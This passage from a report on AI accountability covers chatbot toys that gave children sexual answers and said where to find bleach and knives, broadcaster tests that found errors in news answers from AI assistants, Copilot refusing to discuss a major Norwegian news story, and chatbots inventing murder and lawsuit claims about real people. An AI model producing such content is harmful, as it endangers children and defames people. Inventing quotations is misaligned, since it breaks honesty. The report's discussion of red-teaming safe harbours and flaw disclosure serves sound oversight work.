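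The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, did not improve in the same way. It gave PIRG sexually explicit answers in 2025, and Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later the bunny gave such answers again, and also suggested where to find bleach and knives. PIRG concluded that whatever Alilo had changed was not enough.

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy's account, but Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no activity from Alilo's internet domain. Two cases are too few to prove that the threat of suspension made the difference, but the contrast is what one would expect if it had.

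Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates media and technology for families, also found faults across the market, judging 27% of the AI toy answers in its assessment unsuitable for children.

### How a developer polices its operators

A developer first controls how customers use its models through its usage policy. Google bars its customers from using its models in products aimed at, or likely to attract, anyone under 18. OpenAI allows products for children but forbids any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" them. Google's rule is easier to check because someone may be able to spot a breach from a toy's packaging, whereas OpenAI's rule requires someone to judge the conversations. Yet PIRG found five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's models and more than 20 whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant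 for adults and teens*, a rewrite of an NBC News story. Some sellers misspelled the product names, so some of the claims may be false.

The developer can also ask questions when an operator signs up. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes how PIRG tested this in March 2026 by applying as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG would use its models and whether the product was for minors. Its question did not stop PIRG from building a simulated teddy bear on its platform, as PIRG also did on OpenAI's and Google's, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News found that Anthropic never showed its additional rules on products for minors to customers who signed up as individuals.

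Once a product is running, the developer can monitor its traffic. OpenAI uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories and flag what looks forbidden. Kumma's sexual conversations ran on GPT-4o, so they passed through a system that OpenAI monitored. Yet OpenAI announced no action until PIRG published them. The classifiers may have missed the conversations, or may have flagged them without anyone acting.

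An explanation of bondage may be acceptable in a conversation between adults but is a serious breach when a child is listening. OpenAI could plausibly miss such a breach because it receives the text and the operator's instructions, which may not mention a child, but does not see the toy, the packaging or the person speaking. It also cannot see answers from Mistral's model, or a filter that FoloToy applies after OpenAI returns its answer. If a toymaker buys access through an intermediary, the developer may know only the intermediary.

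After finding a breach, a developer can warn the operator, suspend it and later reinstate it. OpenAI mentioned no warning in its short statement about FoloToy and did not disclose the terms of the suspension. Unlike a halt in sales, cutting off access can affect toys already in children's bedrooms, but only those that depend on that developer. An owner could already switch Kumma to Mistral, and if AFP is right about Coze, FoloToy found another supplier.

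### Toy regulators and lawmakers

The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates toy safety in the United States. The violations Murray and colleagues list from its notices for the first half of 2025 concern lead, banned plasticisers and labelling. The commission cannot automatically order a recall, so almost all recalls are voluntary. Even when a toy contains too much lead, the commission often depends on the company's cooperation.

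Members of Congress have mostly written letters. In December 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to six toymakers, including FoloToy, about the risks of their products. In February 2026 they wrote again to Curio, the maker of the Grok rocket, to ask for more information. In March, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were deceptively marketing unsuitable AI toys, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), published by Duckworth's office.

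Some campaigners would rather ban the toys. Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* offers states a model bill that would prohibit all of them, and Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reported that advocates were still pressing states to act in December 2026. California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s on 1 January, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026). That source is a blog, which is weak evidence for a change in the law, but such a pause would at least apply regardless of which AI model a toy used.

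All of these measures are harder to enforce when nobody knows who made the toy. In November 2026 the BBC tested an AI plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a message for people at risk of self-harm. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody could find the manufacturer.

### Whether developers should be the enforcers

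The first argument for relying on developers is that they can act quickly. OpenAI acted within about a day of PIRG's report, without needing a court order or a new law, whereas New York left its faulty chatbot online for 22 months. The bear was also better when it came back.

It is uncertain how much of that improvement OpenAI caused. FoloToy had already promised to withdraw Kumma, and it faced bad publicity just before Christmas. Landymore thought the repair was largely a switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, but this cannot be confirmed because accounts of the model conflict. If a newer model solved the problem, other toymakers could adopt it too, but if FoloToy's own filters did, they would need to know how those work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents. Its entry, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children*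 (2025), records the dangerous answers and the safety review but does not describe the repair.

OpenAI also depended on an outside tester to find the fault, although it had access to the traffic itself. PIRG has tested only a handful of toys each year, while campaigners counted more than 50 on Amazon's US site alone in November 2026. OpenAI also has a financial interest in how it judges operators, because it earns money from them and had announced a partnership with Mattel, one of the largest toymakers, earlier in 2025. In Bovens's terms, FoloToy had to answer to a company that could cut off its default model, but nobody with comparable power questioned OpenAI about its monitoring or its reasons for any reinstatement.

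Suspension therefore worked well as an emergency measure, but it was a poor way to find the fault or confirm the repair, and PIRG had to do both.

It also did nothing for the people who had bought the bear. The usage policy is between OpenAI and FoloToy, so a parent could report a breach but could not insist on a suspension or object to its end. In its statement, FoloToy did not offer refunds or promise to notify existing owners. A parent might bring a small claim, as Moffatt did, but would have to pursue a seller in Singapore over a $99 toy. Damages for what a child had heard would also be hard to calculate.

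In November 2026 more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s, warn families who already owned one and offer refunds. In replies reported by Daily Voice, Amazon said it required sellers to comply with the law and eBay said it continually evaluated its policies, but neither company mentioned refunds.

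## News answers tested by broadcasters: outside testers who can find failures but not fix them

Public broadcasters have twice tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news, and both times their journalists found significant problems in about half of the answers. The assistants stayed online after the tests, but Apple switched off its AI summaries of news alerts about a month after the BBC complained about a false headline. The BBC could not order the companies to fix the problems in either case.

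### A false headline beside the BBC's logo

An iPhone can condense several notifications from one app into a single sentence. In December 2024 this feature, part of a set of tools called Apple Intelligence, summarized BBC News notifications with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the murder of a health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC's logo appeared beside the summary, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*, so readers could reasonably think the BBC had written it.

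The same feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) recorded both errors on his blog. He believed that a small Apple model produced the summaries on the phone. If so, Apple probably had no copy of the false headlines, and only the people who saw them could report them. Only Apple, as both developer and operator, could fix the feature.

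Apple first promised an update that would make clear when Apple Intelligence had summarised a notification, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). Readers would have known which sentences to doubt, but the label would not have corrected any errors. Cult of Mac reported that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted Apple to drop the news summaries altogether.

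In January 2025 Apple turned off AI summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next iPhone software. According to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*, Apple also put the remaining summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen. Summaries continued for other kinds of app, and MacRumors described the removal for news as temporary. Apple had stopped the failure without correcting the model, and people who had read the false headline could not learn from these changes that it was wrong.

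### The BBC's first test

In the same month as its complaint to Apple, the BBC tested four assistants that can search the web: Perplexity, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. It asked them 100 questions on topics that people had searched for on Google, such as "Is vaping bad for you?", and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the blocks for the test.

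Forty-five BBC journalists graded 362 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sources, impartiality, context, the distinction between fact and opinion, any opinions wrongly attributed to the BBC, and the overall treatment of BBC material. An inaccuracy counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

The BBC published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants*. The journalists found a significant problem in 51% of the answers and at least a minor one in 91%. Of the answers that cited BBC material, 19% introduced a factual error. For example, Gemini wrote that Britain's National Health Service advised smokers to quit by methods other than vaping, but the service recommends vaping as a way to quit.

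Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, warned that the companies were "playing with fire", Press Gazette reported. The BBC asked them how they would correct the problems. It also pointed out that assistants, unlike news organisations, have no mechanism for publishing corrections. Someone who reads a false answer and closes the window will normally never learn that it was wrong.

### Twenty-two broadcasters repeat the test

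The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. Each organisation put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025, again asking them to use its own reporting where possible. In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

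The broadcasters found a significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' news answers and some problem in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, which had faults such as a link that did not support the claim or no link at all. Significant problems with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations, affected 20% of answers, and significant problems with missing context affected 14%.

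| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sources | Factual accuracy, without quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini's results in the first column are far worse than its rivals', almost entirely because of its sources. It had the fewest significant problems with factual accuracy of the four assistants. A correct answer without a usable source counts as a significant problem because the reader cannot check it, even though it does not mislead the reader about the news, so the 45% is not the share of false answers.

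Some answers failed in several ways at once. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as if it were news, and linked it to a video from a British newspaper. Perplexity answered a question about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham with two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and a third with altered wording. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

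The assistants did worst on complicated or fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup.

### Broadcasters as judges in their own cause

The graders had an interest in the result, because assistants use broadcasters' reporting, often without permission, and may draw readers away from broadcasters' websites. The EBU and BBC used the study to ask for more control over their material and more prominence for public broadcasters. In the first round, many journalists graded answers that cited their own articles. This helped them notice changed quotations, but may also have made them quick to call a missing nuance significant.

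As precautions, the organisers hid the assistants' names, wrote definitions for each grade and, in the second round, had project teams check every problem that a journalist had marked as significant. Those checks could remove false alarms but were less likely to find errors that a journalist had missed. The checkers also worked for the broadcasters. In the first round, a small test found only moderate agreement between different journalists' grades. Grades for accuracy depend less on taste than grades for context do, so the 20% figure for accuracy is more reliable than the 45% figure.

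The test also differed from ordinary use. Few people begin a question by asking for sources from a particular broadcaster, and the request may have encouraged assistants to credit that broadcaster with material from elsewhere. Lifting the blocks on the broadcasters' websites helped the assistants by giving them reporting they cannot normally reach. The organisers chose the questions from real searches without considering how difficult they were.

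Only the BBC has results from both rounds. In its tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with an accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the fall in accuracy problems could be chance, but the fall in significant problems probably is not. Two changes in method affect the comparison in opposite ways. The first round mostly used paid versions and the second used free ones, which may hide some improvement. But the second round's questions had to be ready earlier, so they covered fewer developing stories, which made the test easier.

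The failures recurred despite some improvement. In February, the BBC had told the public and the companies about outdated information, altered quotations and false attributions, and its partners found all three problems again a few months later.

### Newer models

The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures in July 2026, which suggests that it had not published a new round by then.

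The nearest substitute is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, the researchers put 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting to six models with web search, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The reporting came from six of the BBC's regional services, including its US and Canadian pages and its Hindi pages. Each question had five possible answers, and a program marked the models' answers.

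The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right answer 95.6% of the time, and GPT-5 85%. These scores can't be compared with the broadcasters' 45%, because choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer and the program did not grade context or tone. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the list from one day's questions, the accuracy of the best systems fell by 11–13%.

Finding the right source was still the main difficulty. More than 70% of the errors occurred because a model found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When it found the right one, it almost always extracted the correct answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, partly because the models relied on English pages that gave different details. When the researchers included a false detail in a question, as someone misremembering a story might, accuracy dropped to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model.

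Newer models were much better at basic facts but still had trouble with sources. Developers have since released stronger models, and nobody has run the broadcasters' full test on them.

### Why Apple switched off its summaries and the others did not

Apple's error was easy to prove because one screenshot showed a false statement, the name of a real man and the logo of an organisation that had never made the claim. The broadcasters' evidence was much more extensive but easier to dispute, since it depended on thousands of individual grades. It also covered four assistants, so no single company had to take the blame.

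Apple gave up little by withdrawing the summaries, which were a small convenience on a phone that people buy for other reasons. Users still received the original alerts. Apple also knew which apps the change should cover, because it already sorted apps into categories such as news. Questions to an assistant don't come sorted that way. A question about vaping may concern health, law or the day's news, and a company that wanted to stop answering news questions would have to decide which ones those were.

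The broadcasters did not want that in any case. They criticised Copilot for refusing to discuss the Frosta case, a major Norwegian story about a doctor accused of abusing patients. They also saw the fall in refusals, from 3% of questions in the first round to 0.5% in the second, as part of the problem, because the assistants attempted answers they could not get right. They asked for fewer errors, visible links and regular published results for each language and country. A company can agree to all of that without having to meet a deadline. Reporters Without Borders had asked Apple for something much easier to verify.

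These reasons are inferences from how the two products work, since neither Apple nor the other companies have published a full account of their decisions. Publicity probably mattered too, because Apple's summaries embarrassed it in front of its customers, while the makers of assistants already warn users to expect mistakes.

### What outside testers have to do without

The broadcasters could count bad answers to their own questions, but they would have needed the companies' logs to count how many people had received similar answers. Auditors with inside access may see such logs, and the DSA lets some researchers request data from the services it covers, but the broadcasters had only the answers. The BBC observed that even the companies may not know how widespread the errors are.

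Testers without inside access also struggle to find the cause of a failure. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a tester who gets no answer cannot tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model refused it or the website cut off the reply. Researchers studying social media can at least look at other people's public posts, but conversations with an assistant are private.

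Some testers risk losing their access. The broadcasters asked harmless questions, so they probably broke no rules. But testers who want to know whether an assistant will produce hate speech or instructions for self-harm have to ask for it, which the companies' terms generally forbid. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether the generator copied protected work. He received no warning or explanation and had to pay for each new account.

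A lawsuit is less likely, but the risk of one can still deter people. In the United States a company might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that forbids getting around technical protections. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

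A tester who finds a fault may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports, identified 96 vendors without any channel for reporting weaknesses, not even an email address for security. Seven more refused reports about AI, including Tripadvisor, which excluded reports of attacks on its AI systems. Most existing channels are for security problems, such as a way into someone else's account, and not for errors such as an invented quotation.

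A company generally does not have to answer an outside tester either. Reuters asked the four companies for comment on the October 2025 findings, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, but they were not obliged to reply.

### A safe harbour for testers

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom had done this kind of testing themselves, proposed that AI companies make two promises. The first, a *legal safe harbour*, is a promise not to sue anyone who tests a company's system in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting faults. Testers would have to report their findings promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. The promise would cover only civil claims,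 so it would not excuse someone who produced illegal images.

The second promise, a *technical safe harbour*, would protect testers' accounts. A university or non-profit organisation could approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse by them. Or a company could let suspended researchers appeal through a transparent process, ideally with independent reviewers.

Companies have serious reasons for their restrictions. A researcher and a person who wants to make a weapon may ask a model the same question, and the text doesn't show which of them is asking. If calling it research were enough to keep an account open, criminals would do so too. Publishing a way past a safeguard can also help others use it before the company has repaired the safeguard.

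Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how a person behaved, and that someone who broke the rules would lose it afterwards. This works well against lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well against account suspensions, which a company has to decide on while the questions are still arriving. Approving testers in advance solves that problem, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies might accept only a few partners and leave out their critics. A small newspaper or campaign group could find it harder to get approval than a well-known university.

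Neither promise would have helped the broadcasters much, because nobody threatened them for asking news questions such as who the pope was. The safety argument for restrictions is also weak for such questions, since criminals could do very little with a list of wrong answers about the news.

### Reporting flaws as well as security holes

A procedure from computer security comes closer to what the broadcasters needed. Under *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, someone who finds a weakness reports it privately to the software's maker and allows a reasonable time for repair before telling the public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes the same arrangement for AI model flaws that are not security holes, with a shared catalogue like the one security researchers use for known vulnerabilities.

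In the case of the answer about the pope, a broadcaster might report to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft that their assistants present former office-holders as current ones, and attach the questions, answers and dates. Each company would have 90 days to respond. The catalogue would then list the flaw, the assistants affected and what each company had done, and anyone could repeat the questions after the next update. A later tester could show at once that the companies had already been told about the failure.

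Alongside their study, the EBU and BBC published a toolkit that describes a good answer to a news question and sorts errors into numbered types, including an over-confident tone and false claims about which sources are available. The toolkit does not require anyone to respond to the errors or set a deadline for doing so.

Flaws of this kind are harder to resolve than security holes. A programmer can often show that a security hole has been fixed, but an assistant's answers vary, so somebody has to decide what error rate is acceptable. The EBU and BBC do not say what that rate should be. The same flaw may also affect several companies at once. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, describes this as a particular difficulty and the existing reporting channels as fragmented.

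Companies have partly adopted these ideas. After reading an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the exact limits remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta also protected security research then, but reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. By 2025, a platform that handles reports for many companies had added a category for AI weaknesses. But 49 vendors with policies on such platforms had not updated those policies for AI, so a researcher could submit a report without knowing whether the vendor would accept it.

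None of these changes requires a company to correct a false answer about the news, so the EBU is also pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism. In July 2026, at a side event of a United Nations meeting in Geneva, it called for enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news.

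## False statements about named people: who can correct a model

A person whom an AI assistant falsely describes as a criminal has more legal protection than the broadcasters, who had no legal right to a correct answer about the news. In the EU, that person can demand that a company correct or erase inaccurate personal data. In the United States, the usual route is to sue for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Both options are open to people who never accepted the developer's terms. But developers have no dependable way to remove a single false statement from a model.

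### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna-based privacy group filed on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, points out that some details were true. Holmen has three sons, and the answer correctly named his home town, Trondheim. Those details would make the story more believable to anyone who knew him.

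Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. By the time noyb filed its complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about a person and no longer repeated the story. The original conversation was still available through its link.

OpenAI already knew that ChatGPT invented facts about people. In April 2024 noyb had complained that the chatbot gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes how it had also presented a former court reporter as a criminal, mixing him up with the cases he had covered. The same kind of failure had therefore recurred, although noyb does not report that ChatGPT repeated the murder story after Holmen's complaint.

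noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case and pointed to its online form for corrections and deletions, according to The Decoder. The authority does not appear to have announced a decision by December 2026.

### Why there is no record to correct

A newspaper can find a false sentence in its archive and delete it, but ChatGPT probably had no stored sentence saying that Holmen had killed anyone. Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, which together determine how likely each possible next word is, so no single parameter contains the information about Holmen.

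Nobody has traced how this answer arose, but the general process is well understood. A question that begins "Who is" usually precedes a description of someone well known, and the name is Norwegian. Once the model has written that Holmen "gained attention due to a tragic event", words about deaths become more likely. After a murder conviction, a long sentence becomes likely, and the one in the answer was described as Norway's maximum. Each step adds words that are plausible given the ones before them, without checking the result against the facts.

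Developers can intervene in three main ways. They can block the answer, give the model better sources or try to change the model itself.

According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), when noyb complained about the date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data but could block it in answers to certain prompts. A filter for a name takes effect at once and works well against that exact name, but like the pharmacy's filter for ibuprofen, it can miss other wordings and block correct answers. It also affects everyone who shares the name.

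An assistant that searches the web, a technique called retrieval, can base its answer on current pages rather than only on the model's parameters. noyb credits the addition of web search with ending the false story about Holmen. But the answer depends on what the search finds. Finding the right source was the main difficulty in the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, and there may be no reliable page about a private person. Retrieval also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so a service that uses the same model without web search could still accuse someone of an invented crime.

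**Unlearning** means training a model a little further so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. This takes much less computing than training a new model, but its effect is partial. The model may stop giving the unwanted answer to the questions used in unlearning but still give it when someone words the question differently. Later training can also bring the material back. Stronger unlearning can damage correct answers about other people, because the same parameters serve many subjects.

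Unlearning is better suited to removing a true fact that a company should not have used, such as a private address, than a claim the model made up. There may be no document about the murder for the model to forget. Retraining the whole model would not guarantee that the false answer is gone, although noyb argues that Holmen cannot be certain without it. A new model that had never encountered his name could still guess when someone asked about him. Training a model to admit that it does not know an obscure person addresses the cause more directly and helps people who have not yet complained, but it also makes the assistant decline some questions it could have answered.

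It is also hard to prove that any of these repairs has worked. Suppose a model still gives the false answer once in every 200 attempts. Someone who asks the same question 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.995 to the power of 100). To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 200, they would need about 600 correct answers in a row, and the result would apply only to that wording and that version of the model. The developer can automate such a test, but Holmen could hardly do it by hand.

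### Accuracy and erasure in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Under Article 5(1)(d) they must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Other articles let people see the data a company holds about them, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have data erased. The right to erasure does not apply where the data is necessary for freedom of expression. These rights can also cover invented pictures, such as the sexualised images of real people that Grok produced on X.

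OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. noyb replies that a company cannot escape a legal duty by announcing that it does not comply, and that blocking an answer leaves the false data in the system. A task force of European regulators concluded in May 2024 that such warnings help users but do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

noyb's argument about data inside the system is more contentious, because it assumes that the model contains personal data at all. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store any, so that people can demand corrections to its answers but not to the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, decided that the answer varies from model to model. It added that an authority could, if necessary, order a company to erase a model it had developed with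 unlawfully processed data. For Holmen, the Hamburg view would make a filter or a web search a sufficient repair, as long as it worked. noyb's view would require a change to the model that OpenAI may be unable to make or verify.

The outcome could depend on the word "reasonable". OpenAI can argue that retraining a model for one person is disproportionate, but it would find it harder to defend sending a template reply to a man its product had called a child murderer.

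The authorities have been slow to decide such questions. Poland's regulator had been investigating a complaint about ChatGPT since September 2023 and had still not decided it in March 2025, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025). Which country should act can also be disputed. A company's main EU office normally determines the lead authority, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in September 2023. noyb argued that Norway could handle the case itself because the Dublin office mostly employed sales staff and had no real power over the model.

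A regulator can order a correction and impose a fine, but the fine does not go to the affected person. Holmen would have to seek compensation in court under the GDPR, because the EU's new product liability directive does not cover harm to reputation.

### Wolf River Electric's invented lawsuit

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, discovered in September 2024 that Google was describing it as the target of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. The claim appeared in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. The attorney general had sued several solar companies in 2022, but not Wolf River Electric.

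Google's summary cited four web pages. According to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), to which the company attached its complaint, none of them mentioned such a lawsuit against Wolf River, and two did not mention Wolf River at all. Retrieval had supplied real pages about a real lawsuit, but the generated text named the wrong defendant.

The complaint also records that the error changed with the question. It quotes six differently worded answers, one dating the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third implied that Wolf River was one of the companies whose settlements had returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

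Google had formal notice by 14 March 2025, when Wolf River served the complaint. Wolf River alleged that the false statements were still online then, six months after its staff had found them. Customers had cancelled contracts, including one worth $150,000, and the company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. It later estimated total damages of $110 million to $210 million. These are Wolf River's own figures, and it would have to prove that Google's summaries caused the losses.

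Google tried to move Wolf River's case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, so a judge sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes it as considerably stronger than earlier cases because Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business.

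### Why Mark Walters lost

That distinction matters because liability in American defamation law depends on how much the publisher was at fault. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, while a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT wrongly described him as accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The error appeared when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, dismissed his lawsuit without a trial.

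Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he admitted he had not believed the answer. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false.

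OpenAI's warnings therefore protected it, but the facts were unusually favourable. The only reader was a journalist who doubted what he read, and the case did not involve a failure that continued after a complaint. A homeowner who sees four links under a summary about a solar company has less reason to doubt it.

### Robby Starbuck's notices to Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, first sued Meta, claiming that its AI had falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and engaged him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement gave him far more than most complainants could expect, including influence over the product, but it did not produce a ruling that others could use.

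He is suing Google for $15 million, after a longer history of complaints. In December 2023 he found that Bard, then Google's chatbot, linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received further letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

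Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that he dates to the nine weeks after the second letter. They include invented accusations of rape, a criminal conviction and a shooting. Four repeat the claim about the Capitol riot, the subject of his dispute with Meta. Any correction Meta made could not help him with Google, because each company trains its own model.

Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, and the judge refused in July (Adams, 2026). The judge had to treat Starbuck's allegations as true and decide only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed him. Google did not argue that the statements about him were true.

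Much of the argument concerned what Google knew. The letters could be evidence of actual malice if they identified the false statements and reached people who could have acted on them, but neither side gave the court copies. Starbuck will also have to show that the individuals responsible for the publication knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. Knowledge elsewhere in the company is not enough. Lawyers may have read the letters while engineers controlled the model, which is a legal form of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. Adams noted that managing such a tool is a team effort and left the question until both sides have exchanged evidence.

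Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule requiring this at this stage, but the objection could matter later. If Google shows that it could not have corrected the model, Starbuck can reply that it could have blocked answers about him. The dispute would then be about whether Google should have accepted the disadvantages of a block.

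Some of Starbuck's evidence is weak. He relies on the chatbot's own statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built in a bias. Google replied that he could hardly call the chatbot unreliable and also rely on these statements. Adams allowed the allegations because they were possible. But a language model does not normally have access to such records, and the chatbot may have made up the figure too. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

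Winning damages is a further obstacle. Delaware law presumes harm for some especially serious accusations, but Google argued for applying the law of Tennessee, Starbuck's home state, which requires proof of actual injury. Adams found that Starbuck's account of emotional distress was enough for now under either law. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* cited a report from autumn 2025 that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, and none of these lawsuits appears to have changed that.

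### The replies about warnings and prompts

According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, Google's spokesperson said that most of Starbuck's allegations concerned Bard's errors, which the company had addressed in 2023, and that anyone creative enough could prompt a chatbot to produce something misleading. The first point does not fit the lawsuit, in which Starbuck dates all the statements to 2025. The second may be right in some cases, and a person who coaxes a chatbot into an accusation and then sues over it has suffered little harm unless other people received the accusation too.

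This argument is weak in the Wolf River case. Google's search box suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name, so they needed no creativity to reach the false summary.

In January 2026 Google again argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, as Mealey's *Google* (2026) reported. This case was brought by James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The summaries probably confused him with another man in the story. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September. Keene then amended his complaint to allege that false statements had continued until late that month, long after he had told Google about them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene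 Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). His allegations have not yet been proved.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, protects online services from being held liable as publishers of information that someone else provided. If a newspaper's website contains a false accusation and Google links to it, the accused person can sue the newspaper but generally not Google. The protection does not cover information that the service helped create or develop.

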